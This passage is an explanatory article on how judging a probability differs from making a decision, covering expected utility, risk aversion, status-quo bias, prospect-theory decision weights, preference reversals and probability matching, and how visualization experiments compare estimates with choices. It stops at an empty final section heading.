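# Judging a probability versus making a decision under uncertainty: accuracy, status-quo bias and risk aversion

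## What is the difference between judging a probability and making a decision?

Psychologists and economists who study judgment and decision making distinguish assessing uncertain information from acting on it. A judgment is an assessment, such as an estimate of how likely something is or an opinion about which of several options is best, and it does not commit anyone to anything. A decision is the choice of one option over others by a person who then faces the consequences.

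Suppose that Ruth and Tom both see a forecast giving a 60% chance of rain this afternoon. Both judge the probability of rain to be 60%, but Ruth decides to take an umbrella and Tom decides not to, and neither has misread the forecast. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) uses a very similar example and mentions some reasons why such decisions might differ, such as the size of the bag, the weight of the umbrella and how much a person minds light rain.

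It is hard to tell from existing research whether people who understand the probability of a hurricane also make more rational choices about evacuating, partly because so few researchers have studied the choice itself. According to a review cited by Oral and colleagues, only 6% of the quantitative evaluations of charting tools for decision support, and 4% of the qualitative ones, included a decision task. The rest gave people tasks such as reading values and spotting trends, presumably in the hope that people who read a chart well will also make good decisions.

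### Judgment, preference and choice

Baruch Fischhoff and Stephen Broomell, two decision scientists, split a decision into judgment, preference and choice. Judgment is predicting what will happen under each option, preference is the weight a person gives to those outcomes, and choice combines the two. Only judgment has a standard of accuracy. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions of a 60% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on those days. Preferences can't be checked this way. The Practice's *Decision Science* (2022), a short account of their review, quotes the pair as writing that "people can prefer whatever they want."

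A choice therefore depends on how much a person values the outcomes as well as on their probability judgment, and an observer can grade only the judgment. Oral and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants played Red Cross managers and decided whether to send blankets to alpacas before a spell of harsh weather. The researchers treated the answers as a measure of how well people judged the probability of temperatures below 32°F. But a participant who sent blankets every time may have read the chart perfectly and sent them because they cared a great deal about the alpacas.

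Expected utility theory is the standard account of how judgment and preference ought to combine. The chooser assigns each outcome a number for how much she values it (its utility), multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total, its expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain, and its two sets of utilities fit Ruth and Tom. Ruth gives 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. For her, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Tom gives the same outcomes 8, 4 and 2. For him, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he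 leaves it at home. They choose differently even though they agree on the chance of rain and rank the outcomes in the same order.

The same arithmetic gives each of them a tipping point. Ruth takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, Tom only when it is above 67%. If Ruth misreads the forecast as 90%, she makes the same choice as before, so her behavior doesn't reveal the error. If Tom makes a much smaller error and misreads it as 70%, his choice changes. An observer can tell from a choice only which side of the tipping point someone's belief falls on, and the tipping point itself depends on preferences that the observer usually can't see.

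In the textbook theory, evaluating and choosing amount to the same thing, since a person picks one option over another exactly when it has more utility for her. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, doubted that this was good psychology. They argued that judgment generally aids choice but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. People can choose in spite of their better judgment, while the reverse makes little sense. They also thought that acting creates its own conflicts, because a person who acts gives up the freedom to do something else and becomes open to regret and responsibility. They still saw judgment and choice as related, since a doctor can hardly choose a treatment without first making a diagnosis. They called when the two are similar and when they differ "a crucial question that has barely been posed."

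Oral and colleagues use four features to tell how far a task is a judgment or a decision. A decision has all four: (1) the person chooses among alternatives and so gives up the rest, (2) the choice concerns the future, (3) it comes with an action, overt or covert, and (4) the person has a stake in the outcome and bears responsibility for it. The more of these features a task has, the more decision-like it is. "How likely is rain this afternoon?" has only the second, while "Will you take an umbrella?" has all four. A consultant who tells a client which house to buy falls in between, because she compares alternatives but the client pays for the house and lives in it. Oral and colleagues quote an interviewee from an earlier study who said that an analyst can name the best thing "and walk away!"

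A task that asks people to pick from a list of options isn't necessarily a decision. Researchers who study perception use these lists for the simplest judgments, such as which of several stimuli is brightest, while economists use them for gambles with money.

Researchers draw the line between judgments and decisions in different places. *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization* (Brumar, Molnar and colleagues, 2024) sorts decisions into three kinds, one of which, CHOOSE, consists of deciding which options are best, so someone who answers "What is the best option?" is making a decision. Oral and colleagues count the same question as a judgment, because answering it doesn't require any further action. Their usage is more helpful for comparing assessment with commitment. In this sense, a judgment task asks for an assessment with no commitment to act, while in a decision task the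 person chooses an option and bears its consequences, either in the scenario or in reality.

### One example with three answers

Oral and colleagues gave participants a task in which a sports team's owner can buy one of several players or do nothing. Here is a smaller version, with payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each option succeeds or fails, and the owner gains or loses as a result.

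| Option | Chance of success | Gain on success | Loss on failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 33% | 30 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Buy the safe player | 90% | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Buy the middling player | 60% | 60 | 20 | 28 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the middling player that is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 20 = 28. An owner who made the same purchase over very many identical seasons would earn about 28 per season on average. In any single season she gains 60 or loses 20.

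Which option is likeliest to succeed? The safe player, at 90%. The payoffs have no bearing on the answer.

Under a common convention, the risk-neutral benchmark, the best option is the middling player because it has the highest expected value. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, so she would be just as happy with a sure 28 as with the gamble on the middling player. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) describes comparing behavior with this benchmark as a common practice in studies of judgment and decision making.

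Suppose the owner is close to bankruptcy. Any loss, whether 10 or 20, would close the team, which she considers as bad as losing 100. For her the safe player is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 and the middling player 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4. Doing nothing is still worth 9.9 because it can't lose her money, so she chooses that.

This owner can give all three answers without contradicting herself or getting any probability wrong. But if "best" means "best for this owner" rather than "highest expected value", then the best option is to do nothing, and the last two questions have the same answer. An experimenter who marks the middling player as correct has assumed that "best" means "highest expected value".

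*Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that a benchmark with known foundations is worth having even if it describes people imperfectly, because it is very hard to learn anything from people's choices without checking them against the predictions of some model. That seems right, provided that researchers try to explain departures from the benchmark before calling them errors, since sensible people can depart from it.

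One common departure is risk aversion, the preference for a safer option over a riskier one with an equal or higher expected value. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) gives the classic definition, in which a person is risk-averse if the sure sum they find exactly as good as a gamble, called the certainty equivalent, is lower than the gamble's expected value. The usual explanation, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is that extra money is worth less to a person the more they already have. Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with equal chances of 20,000 ducats and nothing. It makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but not for a pauper, though both face the same odds.

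The team owners illustrate this explanation. Suppose one owner's whole fortune is 20 and her utility is the square root of her final wealth. If she buys the middling player, she ends up with either 80 or nothing. That gamble has an expected value of 28, but its certainty equivalent is only 9.8. The safe player leaves her with either 40 or 10, a gamble with a certainty equivalent of 16.1, so she buys the safe player. With a fortune of 2,000 and the same utility function, she would buy the middling one.

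Economists have built most of their models of risk aversion on this idea, but *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* (O'Donoghue and Somerville, 2018) notes that economists and psychologists have since found various problems with it as a description of how people choose. Philosophers also dispute it as an account of rational choice. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rivals to expected utility, lists risk aversion among the four major challenges to the claim that the theory covers all rational preferences.

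The safe player is also the option most likely to succeed, so a participant who picks it may be risk averse or may have considered the probabilities and ignored the payoffs. An experimenter can't tell which from the choice alone.

Status-quo bias is the tendency to choose the current state more often than its merits justify. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, observed that most real decisions, unlike those in economics textbooks, include an option to do nothing or to stay with one's current or previous decision. People in their experiments chose that option disproportionately often, and the same pattern was substantial in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programs. The owner on the edge of bankruptcy doesn't have this bias, since doing nothing is her best option. An owner with plenty of money who does nothing probably does have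 it, if she would have bought the middling player when shown the same options with none of them described as the current state. Some people also prefer inaction whether or not it preserves the current state, which psychologists call omission bias. The two biases look the same in the team example because doing nothing also keeps the team as it is.

### Three contrasts

Researchers who report a difference between "judgments" and "decisions" may have compared a number with a choice, a likelihood judgment with an outright prediction, or answers to "which is best?" with answers to "what do you choose?" Each experiment discussed here tests only one of these contrasts, and its result doesn't carry over to the other two.

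Kale and colleagues showed people charts of the points that a fantasy sports team might score with and without a new player, and asked how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player. The same people then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player, in the hope of an award worth $3.17 million. Their final balance determined a real bonus. Without the player, the team had a 50% chance of the award. A risk-neutral person should therefore have paid only if the player raised that chance by more than 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points, which was the case when the correct answer to the "out of 100" question was above 74. Someone who answered 80 and then refused to pay would have departed from this benchmark without contradicting herself, because only people who paid could lose money and she may have hated the thought of losing. Inferring a person's decision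 from her probability judgment therefore requires an assumption about her preferences.

Likelihood judgments and outright predictions should closely match, since a person who thinks one team is more likely to win should predict that it will win. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, showed 269 students a video of the end of a close basketball game and promised each a candy bar if the team they had been assigned by coin toss won. The experimenters stopped the video with ten seconds left and asked some students which team they thought would win and others which team was more likely to win. Of the students who made a prediction, 75.4% named their own team, compared with 48.9% of those who judged likelihood. The students who predicted showed desirability bias, the habit of forecasting the outcome one wants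 more often than the evidence warrants. Because both groups chose between the same two teams, the gap can't come from a difference between a sliding scale and a forced choice.

Still, this kind of prediction doesn't meet the four-feature definition of a decision. The candy bar depended on the team, not the forecast, so a wrong forecast had no consequences. Park and colleagues also mention that many petroleum experts predicted a well would succeed after putting its chances below 30%. This is harder to excuse than refusing to pay for a player, because a prediction, unlike a purchase, has no gains or losses that could justify it. Unless the experts had some other reason to sound hopeful, they were inconsistent.

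The remaining contrast changes only the question. Oral and colleagues gave two groups the same charts and five options, including a safe one and a do-nothing one. One group said which option was best for a team owner, and the other said which option they chose. Nobody earned a bonus for a good answer. Each person saw only one version of the question, so that judging first couldn't influence a later choice. The researchers scored every answer by expected value. They found no clear difference between the groups in one experiment, but in another the people who chose gave somewhat better answers.

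It's less obvious here what a consistent person should do. If she takes "best" to mean best given her own preferences, she should pick the same option under both wordings. If she takes it to mean the highest expected value, or what would suit an owner with more money to lose, she can name the middling player as best and still choose the safe one for herself. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from people thinking harder or feeling more responsible when the choice is theirs, or from people taking the two questions to be about different things.

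## Why might the two tasks give different answers from the same information?

A choice can differ from a judgment because of what the chooser wants, as it did for the owner close to bankruptcy. Psychologists have also proposed explanations that don't depend on unusual preferences. People may give a probability too much or too little weight when they act on it, they may not think about the probability at all, or they may examine the evidence more carefully because they will have to live with the result. Most of these explanations imply that choices will be less accurate than judgments, but the last implies that they will be more accurate.

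### Decision weights

In expected utility theory, an outcome with a 10% chance counts for a tenth of its full value. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe more realistically how people choose. It replaces the 10% with a decision weight, which measures how much the probability actually influences the choice.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the sums of sure money that 25 people considered as good as various gambles. Every gamble came with stated odds, so nobody had to judge a probability. For gains, they fitted the weights with this function:

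$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for the similar curve that applies to losses. For a 10% chance of a gain, 0.1 and 0.9 raised to the power 0.61 are 0.245 and 0.938. Their sum, 1.183, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.318, so the weight is 0.245 divided by 1.318, or about 0.19.

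| Stated probability | 5% | 10% | 33% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight (gains) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1 |

People with these weights overreact to small chances and underreact to moderate and large ones. Raising the chance of a prize from 95% to 100% adds 0.21 to its weight, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.03. The median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78, so the same person could seem to seek risk in one question and avoid it in the next. *Risk Attitudes* (1995) attributes this pattern to the probabilities rather than to how people value money, because it appears over a wide range of payoffs.

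Careless answers don't explain why people overweight small chances. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata with master's students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of a prize at an average of three times its expected value. The experiment gave weaker evidence that people underweight large chances, because the students showed little risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the use of selling prices, which are generally higher than values inferred from choices.

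Outside casinos and laboratories, people rarely know the odds. In *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, Tversky and Craig Fox extended decision weights to events with unknown probabilities. The result was the two-stage model, which Fox and Tversky, in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, write as

$$V(x, A) = v(x)\, w[P(A)]$$

Here V is the value of a ticket that pays x dollars if event A happens, v(x) is how much the person values the money, and P(A) is her judgment of A's probability. She first judges the probability, then transforms it with the same curve w that describes her choices about known odds.

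Fox and Tversky tested the model during the 1995 professional basketball playoffs. Participants priced bets on random draws of poker chips from an urn and bets that a particular team, division or conference would win. They also estimated the probabilities of those wins. If the model is right, a person's price for a basketball bet can be predicted from her estimate of the probability of that win and her price for an urn bet with the same probability.

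The results fitted the model and broke a rule of the classical theory. Suppose eight teams remain and someone owns a ticket on each that pays $100 if that team wins. The full set is worth $100 because one team must win, so under the classical theory a risk-averse owner who prices the tickets one at a time should reach a total of at most $100. But people who judge the teams separately tend to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. If the owner gives each team a 20% chance, the probabilities sum to 160%. The weighting curve then turns each 20% into a weight of 0.26, and if she values money in proportion to its amount, she prices the set at about $209. Of the extra $109, $60 comes from her beliefs and $49 from the weighting.

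Professional options traders seem to make only the first of these errors. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) found that traders priced gambles with known odds at their expected value, but their prices for bets on future stock values violated expected utility theory. Experience with odds may straighten a person's weighting curve without making their probability judgments add up correctly.

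In the two-stage model, a choice includes every error in the probability judgment plus the distortion from the curve. But the distortion often doesn't change the choice. Because the curve always rises, someone picking between two bets with the same prize will pick the one she judges likelier. The distortion can change her choice only when the payoffs differ, as they do for the team owner.

With the 1992 weights alone, the middling player remains the best buy, at about 21 against 12.5 for the safe player and 10 for doing nothing. Only the value of doing nothing is unchanged, because a 33% chance has a weight of 0.33, so buying either player looks less attractive by comparison. The order changes only when we add two more estimates from the same experiment. One is loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain, here 2.25 times as heavily. The other is a slight decline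 in the value of each extra dollar. The safe player then comes out at 7.0, doing nothing at 6.7 and the middling player at 5.1, so a typical participant from 1992 would buy the safe player even after judging every probability correctly.

This arithmetic is the same whether the question is "Which option is best?" or "What do you choose?" Someone naming the best option may weight the probabilities in the same way as someone making a choice. Decision weights therefore predict a gap between probability estimates and choices, but no gap between two groups that pick from the same list when the question is worded differently.

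The figure of 0.61 isn't a fixed property of people either. Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting*, trace the curve to the distinction people draw between "not happening", "a chance" and "happening". They found that people categorize uncertainty differently when they read numbers than when they read verbal labels, and that the shape of the curve changes with the categories. Some of the curve may come from cognitive noise, random error between a belief and an answer, since the 1992 participants gave rather different values for the same gamble in different sessions (an average correlation of 0.55). The model also assumes that the stated probability accurately measures belief, although risk aversion can distort probability reports when money depends on them.

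### Response mode

The kind of answer people are asked for can change how much weight they give to the same facts. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in the early 1970s that people may choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. Fox and Levav, in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, give an example with a 31% chance of $16 and a 97% chance of $4. Most people put a higher price on the 31% chance but said they would rather have the 97% chance.

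The usual explanation of these preference reversals is compatibility. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the dollar prizes, and $16 looks much bigger than $4. People choosing between the options give more weight to the chance of winning.

Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described a related pattern, the prominence effect, in which people who choose give extra weight to whichever attribute they consider most important. For example, a town councillor who has to choose between a road scheme that saves more lives and one that costs less may pick the first because that is easy to justify. If she instead has to state the cost at which the two schemes would be equally good, a task psychologists call matching, she has to trade lives against money and will probably give money more weight than she did when choosing.

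Both effects come from comparing pricing or matching with choosing, not from comparing probability estimates with choices, and the gambles come with stated probabilities. But they show that an experimenter who collects numbers from one group and choices from another has changed the response mode as well as the task.

They also don't imply that either kind of answer is more accurate. The 31% chance of $16 has an expected value of $4.96 and the 97% chance of $4 has one of $3.88, so here the prices rank the gambles as a risk-neutral person would and the choices don't. If the larger prize were $12, that gamble's expected value would be $3.72. Someone drawn to the larger prize might still price that gamble higher, and then the choices would match the risk-neutral ranking instead.

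The wording of a question can change the answer even when both tasks are judgments. Fox and Levav asked 135 business students at Duke University about upcoming games against the University of North Carolina. In one group, 75% thought Duke was more likely to win in men's basketball than in men's fencing. If the two groups' answers had been consistent, about 25% of the other group would have thought North Carolina was more likely to win in basketball than in fencing, but 44% did. The students followed basketball closely and knew little about fencing, and this familiarity made them more likely to choose basketball whichever team the question asked about.

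Fox and Levav suggest that people who compare two events look mainly at the evidence for each, while people who state a probability also have to consider the evidence against. Suppose a student can think of six reasons why Duke will win at basketball and four why it won't, but only two reasons why it will win at fencing and one why it won't. If she weighs the reasons equally, she should give the basketball win a probability of 60% and the fencing win 67%. But if someone asks her which win is more likely, she may say basketball because she can think of more reasons for it. Consistent with this, Fox and Levav found that more people called the familiar event "more likely" than gave it a higher probability. These students weren't making a choice with consequences, so a mismatch between the probabilities people state and the event they call more likely isn't enough to show that deciding differs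 from judging.

### Choosing without judging likelihood

Rottenstreich and Kivetz argue in *On Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* that people often choose without judging a probability, contrary to what the two-stage model assumes. In their view, people frequently use a rule of thumb based on other features of the situation, such as whether a reward is fair payment for the effort.

In their first experiment, 396 students at the University of Chicago imagined paying $2 to join a sandwich shop's reward program. Members earned one or two free sandwiches after buying either ten or twenty. Half of the students estimated the probability that they would eat enough sandwiches before they decided whether to join, and the other half decided first. The average estimate was 79% for ten sandwiches and 44% for twenty, and it didn't depend on which question came first. The percentages who joined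 did:

| | Ten sandwiches to buy | Twenty sandwiches to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated first, one free sandwich | 58% | 42% |
| Estimated first, two free sandwiches | 79% | 46% |
| Decided first, one free sandwich | 54% | 34% |
| Decided first, two free sandwiches | 57% | 60% |

When the reward was two free sandwiches, students who had just estimated their chances of earning it were much keener on the program that required ten purchases than on the one that required twenty. Students who decided first were about equally keen on both, even though they later thought they were much less likely to earn the reward in the twenty-purchase program. Rottenstreich and Kivetz think these students saw buying twenty sandwiches as effort that deserved a decent reward. Each percentage comes from only about fifty people, but the two groups differed in the way the researchers predicted.

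The second experiment used events outside the participants' control. They played the chief executive of a conglomerate and stated the most they would bid for a start-up, worth $225 million if its robot controller reached the market and $10 million if it didn't. Some read that the start-up already had a working prototype, others that it was still trying to build one. MBA students bid about twice as much when the prototype existed ($51 million against $25 million). History students bid about the same in both cases ($72 million and $71 million). When the instructions added that they would have to form their own estimate of the chances of success, history students bid $78 million with the prototype and $57 million without it. History students without this reminder wrote longer justifications than those who had it, so laziness doesn't explain their similar bids.

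Rottenstreich and Kivetz conclude that people who neglect likelihood make mistakes and often take too much risk. Their data support the claim about mistakes better than the claim about risk. After the experiment, the history students put the chance of success at 57% with a prototype and 35% without one, which makes the start-up worth about $133 million or $85 million to a risk-neutral bidder. They bid less than that in every condition. The reminder made their bids respond to the odds but didn't bring them closer to these values. The average shortfall was about $37 million without the reminder and $41 million with it. Rottenstreich and Kivetz also cite work by Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten on how assessing probabilities can make decisions worse.

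If people choose without judging likelihood, probability estimates should be more accurate than choices, and making an estimate first should change the choice that follows. This explanation is weakest when people are shown the probabilities. Rottenstreich and Kivetz mention an experiment by Hogarth and Kunreuther in which people who received probability information used it, while people who didn't argued from the features of each option. Participants who look at a chart of five players' chances are more like the people who received the information, though some may still ignore it.

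### Feeling competent

People may prefer to bet on one event over another that they consider equally likely. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, asked people general knowledge questions and had them state how confident they were in each answer. Participants could then bet on their answer or on a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. Someone who was 75% sure, for example, could bet on being right or on drawing one of 75 winning chips out of 100.

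People favored the lottery when they felt unsure and their own answers when they felt sure, though they would have had no reason to favor either bet if they cared only about the probability. Participants who played for cash chose their own answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or lower, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or higher. For unpaid participants, the figures were 22% and 69%. Heath and Tversky call this the competence hypothesis: people like to bet where they feel knowledgeable and avoid bets where they feel ignorant.

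Confidence and knowledge go together in a quiz, so Heath and Tversky also separated them. They recruited students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the other way round, and had them rank sets of three bets, one on each subject and one on a lottery, with the same stated chance of winning. Students put the bet in their strong area first in 192 of 345 rankings, but those bets would have won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for bets in their weak area and 69% for the lottery. The strong-area bets did worst because the students were most overconfident about the subject they knew best.

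In another experiment, students priced bets without stating any probabilities. Each bet paid $15 if a statement was true, and different students priced the bet on the opposite statement. Some statements concerned familiar things, such as the distance between New York and San Francisco, and others unfamiliar things, such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. Averaged over both sides, students priced the familiar bets at $7.12 and the unfamiliar ones at $5.96, a premium of nearly 20%. One side of each pair must win, so the premium can't come from thinking the familiar statements more likely to be true.

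The competence effect makes choices less accurate than judgments by adding an influence unrelated to the chance of winning. Heath and Tversky doubt that anyone can reliably work out people's beliefs from their bets. But the effect may depend on comparison. Most people would rather bet on a box with 50 red and 50 green balls than on a box with an unknown mixture. Heath and Tversky attribute this preference, known as ambiguity aversion, to feeling ignorant about the mixture. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that it seems to disappear when each person considers only one of the boxes. If feelings of competence work the same way, they matter most when a person can turn to a more familiar bet, and much less when all the options are players shown on the same kind of chart.

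### Guessing in proportion to the odds

Someone can know a probability and still not act on it sensibly. Suppose that a light turns red on 70% of trials and green on the rest, in random order, and that a person earns a point for each correct prediction. She should predict red every time, which would make her right on 70% of trials. Many people in experiments like this instead predict red on roughly 70% of trials, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who does this is right on only about 58% of trials, because she correctly predicts red on 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and green on 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

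If the likelier color has probability p, matching lowers the share of correct predictions by (1 − p)(2p − 1) compared with always predicting that color. The difference is zero at 50%, where every strategy does equally well, and at 100%, where only one color appears. It is greatest at 75%, where matching is right 62.5% of the time and always predicting the likelier color is right 75% of the time.

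Matching makes judgments more accurate than choices, because a matcher estimates probabilities perfectly but predicts outcomes poorly. It also makes her beliefs hard to infer from a single choice. When she predicts green, an observer would wrongly conclude that she thinks green is likelier, and could learn what she believes only from how often she predicts green over many trials.

One plausible reason for matching is that people look for a pattern that would let them be right every time. This explains repeated predictions about one event better than it explains a single decision about an umbrella or a set of trials that each show new players. A similar idea has been more useful for one-off forecasts, such as the basketball viewers' hopeful predictions. Psychologists suggest that people who have to name a winner go beyond their estimate and follow a hunch.

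### Responsibility and personal stake

Bearing the consequences could make people's decisions better than their judgments, because they pay more attention when the outcome affects them. It could also make their decisions worse, because they try to avoid blame and regret.

Heath and Tversky explain the competence effect by credit and blame. An expert who bets on a football game can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset. A novice gets little credit for winning, because it looks like luck, but can be blamed for losing, because it looks like ignorance. People therefore have a reason to avoid bets that would make them look foolish, even if the chance of winning is the same. In one of Heath and Tversky's tests, 67% of 184 people would rather guess whether a random stock would rise or fall tomorrow than whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. The odds are equally unknown, but a guess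 about yesterday may already be wrong.

There is little evidence that a stake improves performance. In Heath and Tversky's quiz, the participants who played for cash spent longer on their answers and got 47% right, compared with 43% for unpaid participants. But the paid group came from economics classes and the unpaid group from psychology classes, so the money may not have caused the difference. The paid group was also at least as overconfident. Tversky and Kahneman report that paying people according to their choices made little difference in simple gambles, and they expect money to help mainly by removing careless errors.

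The most direct evidence comes from the experiment in which people who chose an option did somewhat better than people who named the best one. Besides the sports team, Oral and colleagues used a scenario in which a country at war could pay one of four organizations to bring supplies to orphans, or pay nothing and wait for its neighbors to help. They suggest that feeling responsible for the children may have made participants more attentive, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results and didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. The participants' own accounts don't help much, since similar shares of both groups reported balancing payoffs against probabilities (50 of the 146 people who judged and 58 of the 155 who decided).

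An earlier study suggests the opposite. According to Oral and colleagues, Dimara and colleagues (2017) showed people a chart of houses by price and size and asked them to pick one, either as an estate agent advising a client or as the buyer. A pick counted as correct if no other house was both cheaper and bigger, and both groups knew this. The buyers were less accurate. Oral and colleagues point out that the buyers compared twenty houses, while their own participants compared five options, and that the house task didn't require weighing payoffs against probabilities. Either difference might matter, but neither explains why a personal stake would hurt in one experiment and help in the other.

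Fear of blame can push people to act as well as to hold back. A team owner who loses money on a bad player may wish she had done nothing, but a leader who leaves orphans without supplies is easier to blame than one who paid for a delivery that failed. In Oral and colleagues' experiments, doing nothing was always either the worst or the second-worst option by expected value, so participants who simply disliked doing nothing would have scored higher without reading the charts any better. An experiment that separates attention from fear of blame would need some trials in which doing nothing is the best option. People who pay closer attention would choose it more often on those trials, while people who fear blame for inaction would still avoid it.

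## How can an experiment compare a probability estimate with a choice?

Estimates and choices are measured on different scales. If someone puts a player's chance of success at 70% when it is really 80%, her estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she then turns down a player worth buying, her choice is wrong, but the error can't be measured in percentage points. To compare the two, researchers can give both tasks the same list of options, work out which choice an estimate implies, or fit a statistical model to each task and compare the biases.

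### Giving both tasks the same options

Because Oral and colleagues gave the people who judged and the people who decided the same five options, they could score every pick by how far its expected value (EV) lay from the worst option towards the best:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{EV_{\text{choice}} - EV_{\text{worst}}}{EV_{\text{best}} - EV_{\text{worst}}}$$

In the smaller team example, the middling player has the highest expected value (28) and doing nothing has the lowest (9.9). The safe player has an expected value of 17 and so scores (17 − 9.9)/(28 − 9.9), or about 0.39.

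With only two options, every score would be 0 or 1, so the researchers used five options and set the payoffs so that the possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Someone who guesses at random still averages 0.5.

The score depends on which options are on the list. If we add a player with an expected value of −20 to the team example, the safe player's score rises to 0.77 and the score for doing nothing rises from 0 to 0.62, although neither option has changed. Scores can therefore be compared only between groups that saw the same options.

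People who choose very differently can also earn the same score. In the first experiment, the safe option scored 0 on the easy and medium questions and 0.5 on the hard ones, while doing nothing scored 0.25 on the easy and medium questions and 0 on the hard ones. A participant who always played safe and one who never did anything would both have averaged 0.17, so the researchers also counted how often people picked each of these two options.

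The score is based on the risk-neutral benchmark, so the owner close to bankruptcy gets 0 for the choice that suits her best. Because neither group states a probability, the method can show whether the wording of the question matters but not whether people misread the chart.

### Working out the choice an estimate implies

Kale and colleagues asked for a probability estimate and a choice on every trial, using a game that connects the two. A team won the award if it scored at least 100 points. Without the new player, its score varied around an average of 100, so it had a 50% chance of winning. The player raised the average by an amount that changed from trial to trial.

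The researchers asked how often the team would score more with the player than without, which isn't quite the same as how often it would win the award. The answer to their question depends on the difference between two uncertain scores, while the award depends on only one of them. The difference varies √2 times as much as a single score. If d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of that difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

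$$\Pr(\text{scores more with the player}) = \Phi(d), \qquad \Pr(\text{wins with the player}) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}\,d)$$

For a risk-neutral person, the break-even chance of winning is 81.5%. This corresponds to a d of 0.63, which gives the cutoff of 74 out of 100. An answer of 80 implies an 88% chance of winning, so a risk-neutral person who gives it would buy, while one who answers 70, which implies a 77% chance, would not.

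Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, applied this rule to the estimates from the experiment to score estimates and choices in the same game money. They found that people's real choices earned more than the choices their estimates implied.

They also set the scale's zero at the average earnings of someone who ignores the charts and makes the same choice every time, about $1.57 million per round. Someone who reads every chart perfectly averages $1.77 million, so the charts can add at most $0.20 million. A group that averages $1.72 million has gained three quarters of that, which is more informative than saying that it earned 97% of the maximum.

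The zero point can change how impressive a result looks. In an earlier experiment, people used charts of predicted arrival times to decide when to leave for a bus. With one type of chart, about half of the decisions earned more than 95% of the best possible payoff. But Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who always left at the same well-chosen time, without looking at a chart, would earn between 90% and 96% of the best payoff, depending on the scenario. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) applied the same scale to an experiment in which people used charts of their competitors' bids to choose their own. With every type of chart, the participants did worse than a rational bidder would have done without one.

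Estimates can score low because people don't see the differences between charts or because they report them badly. Suppose someone says 60 whenever the true answer is 80, and 50 whenever it is 65. Her estimates imply that she should never buy, yet she can tell good players from bad ones. Wu and colleagues separate the two problems by replacing each reported number with the true probabilities that usually go with it, a step known as calibration, and scoring the estimates again. Suppose a group's raw estimates would earn $1.61 million and its calibrated ones $1.73 million. The $0.12 million recovered by calibration, three fifths of what the charts can add, is the loss from not using the information well (optimization loss). The calibrated estimates still fall $0.04 million short of the best possible score. This shortfall, a fifth of what the charts can add, is the loss from not distinguishing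 between charts (belief loss). Calibration works much less well for yes-or-no choices, because many different beliefs lead to the same answer.

Scoring implied choices can penalize a small error and ignore a large one. Someone who reports 76 when the truth is 95 counts as right, while someone who reports 73 when the truth is 75 counts as wrong. The rule also assumes the person is risk neutral, so a gap between her implied and real choices may only mean that she isn't risk neutral. The estimate must also be of the probability that determines the payoff. Wu and colleagues point out that the chance of outscoring the old team was harder to read from the charts than the chance of winning the award, and less relevant to the purchase. They would have preferred a question about how much the player improved the chance of winning.

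### Fitting a model to each task

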